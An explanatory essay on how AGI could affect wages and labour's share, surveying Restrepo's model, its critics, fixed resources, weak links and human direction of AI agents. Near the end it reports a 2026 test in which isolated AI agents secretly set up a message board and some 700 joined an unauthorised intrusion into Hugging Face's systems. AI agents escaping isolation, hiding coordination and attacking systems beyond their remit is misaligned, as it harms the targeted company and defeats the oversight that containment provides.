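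Lichtenberg thinks 2026 looks more like the algorithm-limited path, citing the pay of skilled trades. Construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects. This fits the builders' premium, but it is weak evidence because any building boom would raise electricians' pay. The shortage of chips suggests instead that compute is the limit. Restrepo allows for a mixture, and some occupations may well be on one path and some on the other.

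### The floor under total wages

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot push total wages below their level before automation. Suppose, as a thought experiment, that 1 per cent of the people in every occupation moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before automation. Because of constant returns, they would produce 1 per cent of the old economy's output, which equals 1 per cent of the old wages because labour was the only input. The rest of the economy would lose what these people now add to it, which is 1 per cent of current wages. If current wages were lower than the old ones, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

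The argument shows that workers are protected as a group, but some workers can still lose. In the table, the writers end up with half of what they started with. They cannot go back to the old economy by themselves, because it also needs builders, who now earn twice as much outside it.

The model also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and income from such inputs would still rise. That helps workers only if they own some of the land. The model also leaves out investment. Benzell argues that if building a robot pays better than building a computer for a person to use, people may end up with worse tools than they had before. He still puts the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today at about 70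 per cent, and says that reading the paper moved his estimate by one percentage point.

The comparison is with an economy that has no automation, but today's economy already has a good deal. In *Discussion*, a formal response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), economists at MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubt that workers would gain from moving from partial to full automation. They cite earlier research finding that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. The example of the writers and builders supports their doubt, since total wages fall from 167 to 125 when machines take over the second task, though they stay above the floor of 100. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but people in 2026 can learn little from it about whether their pay will fall.

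### Doubts about the premises

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can replace people in everything. Their main example is sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. In his slides, Restrepo answers that human sport and art must compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even if everybody valued some art without limit, only a few performers would earn the growing wages.

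The objection weakens the definition of AGI more than the prediction about growth. Thompson and colleagues themselves note that output can grow without limit if machines can do *enough* kinds of work, even if they cannot do all of them. The labour share still goes to zero if there is a ceiling on what people will pay for human-only work, but not if people spend a steady fraction of a growing income on being served, taught or entertained by other people. In that case, Restrepo's few performers would together take a large share of income, so his reply is more about how widely those wages are shared than about how large they are in total.

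There may also not be enough compute. Thompson and colleagues pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out and applying unfamiliar rules. The best AI score at the time was 16 per cent, compared with a human average of 62 per cent, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. They suggested that matching people on such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more compute.

That evidence is now out of date. By the end of 2025, a commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in a separate competition rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year. The winning programs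 in that competition can run offline, which suggests that a high score does not require a giant data centre.

The rest of the argument about compute has held up better. Thompson and colleagues show that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The graphics chips that run most AI kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms made up the difference. Between 2014 and 2023, their gains were equal to a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Algorithms have limits too, and if both sources of progress ran out, more compute would cost proportionally more. Firms might then stop adding it while people were still cheaper for many tasks. In the first example above, labour would keep 10 per cent of income forever if compute stopped growing at 900. *Moravec's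 Paradox and Restrepo's Model* makes the same point about physical work, where labour keeps a positive share if compute is bounded or if machines can never do some essential tasks.

Restrepo also assumes that workers receive their marginal product. A worker who saves the economy 100 units of compute can claim the value of those units only while the market stays competitive. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI systems could become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and might then change the rules that determine pay.

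Their last objection is to the assumption of constant returns to scale. In the model, F turns work into consumers' wellbeing as well as goods, so the assumption has to hold for both. Thompson and colleagues point out that people change what they buy as they get richer, have enough of some things, and want others mainly because their neighbours lack them. Some materials, such as rare earths, are also hard to replace with any amount of work. Wages are sensitive to the assumption. If a tenfold increase in the pool of compute and labour raised output only eightfold, the value of a unit of compute, and every wage tied to it, would fall by about a fifth or more each time the pool grew tenfold.

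## How scarce inputs change the result for wages

Restrepo's model assumes that machines can do all work and that only compute and people are scarce. Under these assumptions, wages stop growing and labour's share of income shrinks to zero. Economists who change the assumptions reach very different conclusions, including wages too low to buy food and an economy in which workers receive almost all income.

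### How easily AI replaces people

Restrepo treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within each kind of work. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a more ordinary kind of capital, which replaces workers only imperfectly. Output is

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is physical capital such as buildings and vehicles, H is hours of human work, a is AI capital and φ is its productivity. The exponent α is physical capital's share, which Yango sets at 0.33, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. The term in square brackets combines human work and AI into one labour-like input, and physical capital multiplies the result.

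Let s be AI's share of what this combined input earns. If AI capital grows by 1 per cent while physical capital and hours stay the same, then

output changes by (1 − α)s per cent

the wage changes by (1 − α − ρ)s per cent

the labour share changes by −ρs per cent

More AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1 (ρ > 0), but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α, or about 3 (ρ > 1 − α). Between those values, more AI raises the wage and lowers the labour share. Yango explains this as two opposing effects. AI raises output per worker by (1 − α)s, but it also reduces the labour share proportionally by ρs. With an elasticity of 2 and AI earning 21 per cent of the combined input's income, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, while the labour share falls from 53 to about 52.5 per cent.

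The pattern is easier to see with a larger change, such as effective AI capital (φa) quadrupling from 25 to 100. In this example, α is a third, the elasticity is 2, and there are 100 workers.

| | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital 25, physical capital 225 | 225 | 1.00 | 44% |
| AI capital 100, physical capital 225 | 330 | 1.10 | 33% |
| AI capital 100, physical capital 400 | 400 | 1.33 | 33% |

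In the last row, physical capital has grown until its return is back at its starting level. If investors always add capital in this way, more AI raises the wage at any finite elasticity. The wage threshold of 3 therefore applies only in the short run, while firms can add AI faster than buildings and vehicles. The labour-share threshold stays at 1.

There are few direct estimates of the elasticity between labour and AI. Yango relies on estimates for capital in general. Most of these are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3, still far below 3. But they are based on machines that could do only part of what workers do. AGI by definition would not have that limitation, so these estimates are a poor guide to AGI.

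### When capital moves from workers' tools to robots

Investors may also prefer to build machines that don't need workers. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, describes an economy that can use capital in two ways:

Y = A × K₁ + K₂^α × (BL)^(1−α)

Owners divide their capital between machines that work alone (K₁), such as the robots in an unstaffed factory, and tools that people use (K₂), so that both uses earn the same return. A is the productivity of capital working alone, and B is the productivity of people. When robots improve, A rises, and only the most valuable tools still earn as much as a robot would. Owners therefore move capital from tools to robots, which leaves people with fewer tools and lowers their wage.

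With α at a third, the wage is proportional to B/√A. A fourfold improvement in robots (A) therefore halves the wage if people's own productivity (B) stays the same. To keep the wage constant, B must grow half as fast as A. This equation expresses Benzell's worry about worse tools. Restrepo's floor under total wages does not protect wages here, because the people in his "no-AGI zone" would need tools, and the owners of capital could earn more from robots than from those tools.

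### Essential work that stays human

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops the premise that machines can do everything. Its starting point is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find effortless, such as seeing and grasping, take a machine far more computation than logic or arithmetic. The paper combines cognitive work, X_c, with physical work, X_p:

Y = A × X_c^(1−β) × X_p^β

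If machines can never do some essential part of the physical work, people keep a share β of all income, however much compute there is. Compute still drives growth, but less strongly. If β is a half, compute grows by 20 per cent a year, and the number of workers and their productivity stay the same, then output and wages both grow by 10 per cent a year.

Labour's share stays constant because the Cobb-Douglas form sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1. If the elasticity is below 1, labour's share rises towards 100 per cent as compute grows. If it is above 1, the share falls towards zero, even though people still do all the physical work.

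Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity is much lower, and use 0.3. Theirs is the elasticity between *tasks*: how well more software can make up for less plumbing, as opposed to whether a robot can replace the plumber. When it is below 1, every task is a "weak link", and the scarcest ones limit total output. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. GDP is then multiplied by

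[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1 per cent. Even if machines did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, roughly half of all paid labour, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. This second gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5 it would be 50 per cent, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

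Computers provide some evidence for weak links. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. This happens when one input becomes abundant and the others do not. This evidence is less useful for predicting the effects of AI that can take over new tasks, because each newly automated task moves income from workers to machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that shift raises capital's share of income, while the growing abundance of machine input lowers it.

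The long-run outcome depends on the share of tasks that people keep. If people always do 3 per cent of tasks, labour's share of income rises to 100 per cent and growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays at about 36 per cent.

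When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the whole US private economy, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend in all three. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still had to be done by people.

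These simulations depend on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking a ChatGPT research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people in the private economy falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The lower rate does not undermine the argument about weak links, but it may change the simulated dates.

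*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor takes the optimistic side. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to happen sooner. Much of this dispute is about how long the weak links will last, and human checking of machine output may turn out to be one of them.

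### A race between automation and capital

Workers can also lose their bargaining position while plenty of work is still beyond machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, lines up tasks by how much computation they need. Machines can do every task below a cut-off that rises over time, and at those tasks a unit of capital is as good as a worker. The tasks are complements. Labour stays scarcer than capital as long as

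share of tasks machines can do < K / (K + L)

With three units of capital per worker, the limit is 75 per cent. Below it, everybody works on tasks that machines cannot do. Above it, there is no longer enough of that work for everybody, so some people have to compete with machines for other tasks, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. The following figures use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

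| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.81 | 94% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 3 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 9 | 4.00 | 50% |

Automation at first raises the wage and then cuts it by more than half, even though a quarter of all tasks still need people. If capital per worker then triples, the wage quadruples, because people are scarce again.

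Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output grow much as they did over the past century. In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other, a range based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess in 2023. Output grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse in this scenario too, then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

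Where wages would settle after full automation is much less clear. Trammell objects to Korinek and Suh's calculation that they would be low. He shows that the result depends on which parameter the modeller holds constant, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice. In Trammell's own version, robots use tools just as people do, and the wage depends on the cost of building a robot. With α at a third, an eightfold fall in that cost relative to other equipment halves the wage. So people could still be well paid if robots could do every job but were expensive to build.

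### How long robots will leave physical work to people

In the worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and start on physical work after 92 years. Until then, people keep half of all income. The paper puts workers' share of income at zero by year 100, though Restrepo's formula would still give them about 17 per cent then.

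The 92-year wait is mostly due to the slow growth in compute that the paper assumes. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure, the wait would be 19 years. At that rate, replacing a world workforce of about 3.5 billion, instead of the example's half a million full-time workers, would add nine years. Each tenfold reduction in the computation needed for physical work would subtract 2.4 years. A labour share that looks safe for a century on the paper's numbers may therefore last only two or three decades.

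These dates cover computation alone. Robots also need hands, motors, batteries and factories, which the model omits. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Only the rewiring is mainly a problem of dexterity, so better robots alone would not be enough to automate the other two.

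### Land, energy and other fixed resources

Every model so far in this section lets investors add more of whatever machines need. A resource that nobody can add to, such as land, changes the result. In the simplest version,

Y = (Q + cL)^(1−θ) × R^θ

Q is compute, L is the number of people, and c is the compute needed to replace one person, which Restrepo calls α. R is the fixed resource and θ is its owners' share of income. The wage is

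wage = (1 − θ) × c × [R / (Q + cL)]^θ

As compute grows, each worker and each machine has less of the resource to work with, and the wage falls. In the table, the economy starts without compute and θ is 0.1.

| Compute plus labour | Output | Total wages | Income of resource owners | Income of compute owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 794 | 71 | 79 | 643 |
| 1,000 | 50,119 | 45 | 5,012 | 45,062 |

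A thousandfold increase in effective labour halves the wage. With θ at 0.3, it would cut the wage to about an eighth. Rent per hectare rises about 500-fold while the wage halves, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before, which matters if growing food still takes land.

Better technology can offset the downward pressure that a fixed resource puts on wages. To keep wages level, productivity must grow at θ times the growth rate of compute. In the earlier example, where compute also does scientific research, technology improves half as fast as compute grows. With θ at 0.1, that is five times the pace needed, so wages keep rising as long as technology keeps improving at that rate.

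Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that productivity cannot keep growing forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would limit wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages then could not stay below subsistence, the minimum people needed to survive, because hunger reduced the number of workers, which pushed them back up. Machines would remove this lower limit, because if an AGI needs less energy than a person to do the same work, its owners can keep adding copies after the wage has fallen below the price of a person's food.

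Barnett also describes a faster way for wages to fall. The world's compute doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would take an enormous effort. For a time, ordinary physical capital could be as scarce as land, and wages would fall through the mechanism behind Yango's short-run threshold. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The long-run mechanism holds under its assumptions, but it doesn't determine when wages would fall. The 20-year figure depends mainly on whether infrastructure and technology can keep up with compute.

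Trammell agrees that decreasing returns and perfect substitution would together lower wages, but he thinks the effect is weak now because resource owners receive only a small share of income. The formula holds that share constant at θ. If compute is a poor replacement for land or minerals, the share will grow as they become scarcer, and wages will fall faster than in the table. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed factor can eventually stop growth while wages collapse.

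In the table, wages and resource income together still rise, as Restrepo replied, from 100 to 151 and then to 5,057. But in the last row, a family with an average holding of land would be about 50 times richer, while a family that rents its home would have half its former income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect most people to become much better off while wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this prediction. The subsistence argument is only about wages, and whether anyone goes hungry also depends on their other income.

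### When limited compute protects jobs

Scarcity can also help workers if it limits machines rather than people. Smith (2024) makes this point in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, responding to AI engineers who are certain that their work will put a lot of people out of a job. In his example, a unit of compute can provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less. The human doctor therefore keeps the work, even though the machine would do it better.

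The example also shows how the price of compute limits the doctor's pay. Since a human hour is worth a fifth of an AI hour, nobody will pay the doctor more than a fifth of the price of the compute. When compute costs $2,000, that ceiling is $400, which doesn't affect the doctor's pay because the appointment is worth only $200. If compute became plentiful and its price fell to $500, the ceiling would be $100, so the doctor would still have a job but earn half as much.

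Smith expects the price of compute to keep rising, because abundant AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. In Restrepo's model, the price falls as compute accumulates and then levels off. So Smith is right that the price does not go to zero, but it rises without limit only if technology keeps improving or another input used with compute becomes more abundant.

Several critics argue that having work does not guarantee good pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* observes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Barnett notes that a job always exists for anyone willing to work for almost nothing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

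Smith also discusses horses, which he says lost their place because they needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Comparative advantage protects people only when AI is held back by a limit specific to it, such as a shortage of chips. It doesn't help if data centres can outbid people for energy and land. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting data centres so that AI never uses too much of the energy and land that people need. He also thinks chips may remain the tighter constraint without any new law, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little.

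In the fixed-resource formula, a cap on compute would stop the wage from falling, but output would then grow only through better technology. Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off, in which slowing automation can benefit workers considerably but sacrifices a growing fraction of output.

### What a taste for human service can sustain

The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of Epoch AI, discusses a "relational sector" as a plausible candidate for what will stay scarce. This is roughly work in which customers pay partly to have a person do it, as they may with a waiter, a tutor or a live musician.

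Services in which customers would never accept a machine have the same effect on wages as physical work that robots cannot do. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. This objection is strong for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but weaker for a wedding or a football match.

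How much this work could pay depends on how spending on it grows with income, Y. Suppose spending is proportional to Y^ε and all of it goes to workers. If ε is 1, people always spend the same fraction of their income on human service, and labour keeps at least that share. If ε is 0.5 and output grows 100-fold, spending on human service grows tenfold. A labour share of 10 per cent would fall to 1 per cent, but each worker would earn ten times as much. Wages rise with output as long as ε is above zero, so even a fairly modest taste for human service would raise them, but it would not stop labour's share from shrinking.

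Smith imagines a society with an average income of $10 million, where people readily pay $300 for a haircut. A hairdresser who gave one haircut an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take in $600,000. That would be a very high income today, but it is 6 per cent of the average in that society, and homes might be priced in line with that average.

Society can also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs keep wages growing even when machines could do every task. The number needed depends on the amount of capital. Under their formula, if 5 per cent of tasks are reserved for people, labour becomes scarce again only once capital exceeds 19 units per worker.

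### Wages, the labour share and growth under each condition

The table below gives long-run outcomes and leaves out general improvements in technology unless stated. Compute or AI capital keeps growing in every row except the one with a cap.

| Condition | Wage level | Labour share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's premises | Settles at a fixed level | Falls to zero | Same rate as compute |
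| AI replaces people imperfectly (elasticity above 1) and physical capital keeps up | Rises | Falls to zero | Continues |
| The same, but physical capital is fixed | Rises if the elasticity is below 1/α (about 3), otherwise falls | Falls to zero | Slower |
| Robots draw capital away from workers' tools | Falls, unless people's productivity grows about half as fast as that of robots | Falls to zero | Continues |
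| Some essential work stays human, elasticity of 1 between tasks | Rises with output | Constant at β | (1 − β) times the growth of compute |
| Some essential work stays human, elasticity below 1 | Rises, then grows only as fast as people improve | Rises towards 100% | Slows to the rate at which people improve |
| A resource is fixed | Falls, unless technology grows faster than θ times compute | Falls to zero | (1 − θ) times the growth of compute |
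| Compute is capped | Stays level | Stays above zero | Stops without better technology |
| People spend a steady fraction of income on human service | Rises with output | At least that fraction | Continues, more slowly than compute |

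## Human judgement in directing machines

People keep a large share of income if some essential work remains theirs. Steering machines, which means setting their goals and correcting their course, may be such work. Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to improve its emergency department. Somebody has to notice that patients with chest pain wait too long, say what would count as an improvement, and decide how many extra errors, if any, a shorter wait is worth.

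### Opportunity judgement and payoff judgement

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a person, such as a product designer, who improves a piece of work step by step. At each step the designer spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and otherwise stops. The ability to spot improvements is *opportunity judgement*. Carrying them out takes effort and *implementation skill*. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to choose the right action once a result is known, as when a doctor knows which treatment to give after a diagnosis.

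Leaving out discounting, the value of the whole job is

value = γ/(1 − γ) × net gain from each improvement

The first term is the average number of improvements. Someone who spots the next improvement half the time makes 1 on average, and someone who spots it 60 per cent of the time makes 1.5.

AI and other tools raise the chance of success or reduce the cost of trying. In the example below, a success is worth 2, each unit of effort costs 1, and the chance of success is the square root of (skill × effort + quality of the tool). Skilled workers have a skill of 1 and unskilled workers 0.5. The example compares tool qualities of 0, 0.25 and 1.

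| Worker | No tool | Moderate tool | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, 1 improvement on average | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Unskilled, 1 improvement | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Skilled, 1.5 improvements | 1.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Unskilled, 1.5 improvements | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The moderate tool helps unskilled workers most, and the gap between the highest and lowest value narrows from 1.00 to 0.88. With the best tool, implementation skill no longer matters, and the gap widens again to 1.00, entirely because of differences in opportunity judgement. Agrawal and colleagues derive this pattern for cases where workers differ much more in implementation skill than in opportunity judgement. They suggest that studies of AI at work have mostly found shrinking differences between workers because AI is still in the first phase.

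Payoff judgement does not always become more valuable, because a tool can reduce people's effort so much that they succeed less often and have fewer good results to act on. There is little direct evidence on either kind of judgement. The paper cites an experiment at a university debating competition, where an AI tool helped weaker debaters to argue more clearly and stronger ones to refute their opponents. That fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure judgement separately from skill.

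### Why full automation might stay limited

Agrawal and colleagues expect full automation to be limited because developers have to build judgement into an automated system beforehand, while a person can adapt to each case. Small losses of judgement compound because the process of improvement ends at the first missed opportunity. Someone who spots the next improvement 80 per cent of the time makes 4 improvements on average. An automated system that is 90 per cent as good spots it 72 per cent of the time and makes about 2.6. To match the person, the system would have to gain 56 per cent more from each improvement, through lower costs or more reliable work.

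They also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive by making a person's judgement more valuable. But this holds only if the automated system's judgement stays the same while the tools improve. They also assume that a machine's judgement can never be better than a person's. If the system spotted the next improvement 88 per cent of the time, it would make more than 7 improvements, and the compounding would favour automation. So the limit they expect on automation follows largely from their assumptions.

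The same three economists make a similar assumption in *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), which ranks questions by their distance, d, from what is already known. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, so their answers lose value steadily and are worth nothing beyond a distance q. Geniuses, human or AI, work out new answers at a cost that rises with the square of the distance:

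value of a routine answer = 1 − d/q

value of a genius's answer = 1 − ηd²

A higher η means a less efficient genius. Suppose q is 0.4, and η is 2 for people and 4 for AI. At a distance of 0.1 from existing knowledge, the human genius's answer is worth 0.98 and the AI's is worth 0.96. At 0.5, the greatest distance in the model, the human's answer is worth 0.5 and the AI's is worth nothing. With AI in unlimited supply, a manager should therefore save the few human geniuses for the questions furthest from existing knowledge.

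Routine workers do much worse. At a distance of 0.3, their answer is worth 0.25 and the AI's is worth 0.64. AI replaces them entirely if its η is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 here, so it can take all the routine work while being far less efficient than a human genius. The geniuses keep their work only because the model assumes that AI is less efficient than they are. The model also takes the questions as given and has a separate manager assign them, so the result is about answering difficult questions rather than choosing which ones to ask.

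### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study who gains when AI can both do the work and advise on it. In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone. People who know less become workers, while those who know more become *solvers*, who spend their time on problems the workers cannot solve.

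If AI can work autonomously, the most knowledgeable people gain in the main version of the model, because they can supervise large numbers of cheap AI workers. People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, since they earn only what an AI agent costs to rent. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. A weak AI competes with them for routine work while the best human experts stop working with them and supervise machines instead, but a strong AI can also help them with problems they could not solve before.

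If AI can only assist, whether for technical or legal reasons, the least knowledgeable workers gain the most, because they get help from a machine that cannot take their jobs. The most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI, and some may earn less than they did without any AI. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI because some compute goes unused. A rule that AI may only give advice would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

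The rule would help the least knowledgeable workers more when giving help takes longer. Suppose the AI can solve 80 per cent of problems and a worker can solve 20 per cent alone. If each request takes 5 per cent of a solver's time, the worker earns 0.77 with autonomous AI and 0.80 with AI that only assists. If each request takes half of a solver's time, the figures are 0.48 and 0.80.

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction to reconcile two sets of findings. An AI assistant in a customer support centre helped the less skilled staff most. But after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives. The second finding is weaker evidence, because many other things also affected hiring after November 2022.

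The most knowledgeable people can gain from AI, but they lose if it can solve every problem. If there is more compute than work to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### What a person who directs 100 agents can earn

In the same model, a solver who supervises AI workers has a team of

number of agents = 1 / [h × (1 − a)]

where h is the share of the solver's time that each request for help takes and a is the share of problems the AI solves alone. If h is 5 per cent and a is 80 per cent, the team has 100 agents. They bring the solver 20 problems, which take up all the available time.

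Suppose a team faces 100 problems, each worth 1 when solved, and the solver can handle 95 per cent of them. The team then produces 95. The agents would produce 80 on their own, so renting their compute costs 80, and the solver earns the remaining 15. Someone who could handle only 90 per cent of problems would earn 10, so about 6 per cent more knowledge brings 50 per cent more pay. Economists call this a superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in income when each person's work reaches a large market or team.

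Better AI gives the solver more agents but lower pay:

| Problems the AI solves alone | Agents per solver | Output | Rent for compute | Solver's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| 90% | 200 | 190 | 180 | 10 |
| 94% | 333 | 317 | 313 | 3 |

A director's pay therefore depends on how much the direction adds and how many others could provide it, and has little to do with the number of agents. Suppose many people could handle 95 per cent of problems and would do the job for 5. If compute still rents for 80, they will undercut one another until the team's output sells for 85, and customers gain the other 10. If compute is scarce, they will instead bid up its rent from 80 to 90, and its owners gain. If a new AI model can handle 95 per cent of problems by itself, these people add nothing as directors and can earn only what one such agent costs to rent.

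Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article about the work of Catalini and colleagues, advises individuals to move from routine execution towards directing AI and exercising judgement. This advice is sensible for one person but would work less well if millions followed it, because people who can direct AI would then be less scarce.

### How many agents one person can direct

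A director's time also limits the size of the team. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that each worker takes up a fraction c of a manager's time, so that the manager can direct at most 1/c workers. AI reduces c, but only to a minimum, f, which represents important decisions that still need a person:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the starting fraction, K is the amount of AI, and γ is now how effectively AI saves the manager's time. If each worker takes up 10 per cent of a manager's time at first and AI can't reduce this below 1 per cent, the largest possible team grows from 10 workers to a limit of 100. If there is no such minimum, team size has no limit.

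Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes this minimum and has not measured it. It may come from uncertainty, differences in judgement or a need for someone to be accountable. The model also describes managers of people, and supervising AI agents may take up time differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee depends on the goal and the field. An editor might be able to direct many agents that check spelling but only a few that investigate a contested story.

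Agents may also learn to coordinate without a manager. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate skill at tasks from the ability to make a group work well together. All three work at Google DeepMind. In their worked example, the best size for a firm is

size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the average coordination ability of its members. At 0.75 the best size is 6, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, bigger is always better, and in a large enough market one giant firm of AI agents takes over.

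The example has 12 specialists, who write or code, and two coordinators, who are poor at both. Before AI arrives, the coordinators still earn 2.41, nearly ten times what they could get outside the firm. AI that matches the average person at writing, coding and coordination reduces their pay to 1.30. If AI then becomes superhuman at writing and coding but no better at coordination, coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39. Coordination now pays better than specialist work, but four fifths less than it did before AI. Once AI coordinates well enough to pass the threshold of 1, some coordinators lose their jobs. The numbers are not forecasts, but the example shows how a skill can become scarcer relative to other human skills while the people who have it earn less.

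### Whether machines acquire judgement too

Catalini and colleagues object to economic models that treat judgement as exclusively human. As AI agents learn to plan and act by themselves, they "internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". An agent that can simulate the results of many possible actions could work out a good plan even in an unfamiliar situation. Humans' advantage in judgement would then keep shrinking as more work becomes measurable.

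Evidence from 2026 suggests that machines have acquired some of this judgement but are weak when results come late. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which models had to choose between ways to continue a piece of work. Their accuracy averaged 62.3 per cent when the deciding evidence had already appeared and 21.0 per cent when it would emerge only after substantial further work. In a comparison of two models, changing the amount of reasoning allowed made little difference overall. The low score does not establish a human advantage, because people might also choose badly before the evidence exists.

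AI agents also have trouble dividing work among themselves. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and most to single agents that had become better at long tasks. In training, groups of agents easily end up working separately.

But agents can organise themselves on a large scale. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. Some 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents needed no human coordinator, but they shared false beliefs about how the test would grade them and pursued an aim that nobody had given them. This is evidence for Catalini and colleagues' claim that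 agents can plan by themselves, but also that someone needs to correct their course.

None of these results directly measures how well a machine chooses a research question or a business to start. Even the tests on Epoch AI's own work, in which no model met the standard for an employee, began with assignments that people had chosen. The objection is therefore strongest for planning how to reach a given aim, and still unclear for noticing which aims are worth having.

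### The ability to choose aims and the right to choose them

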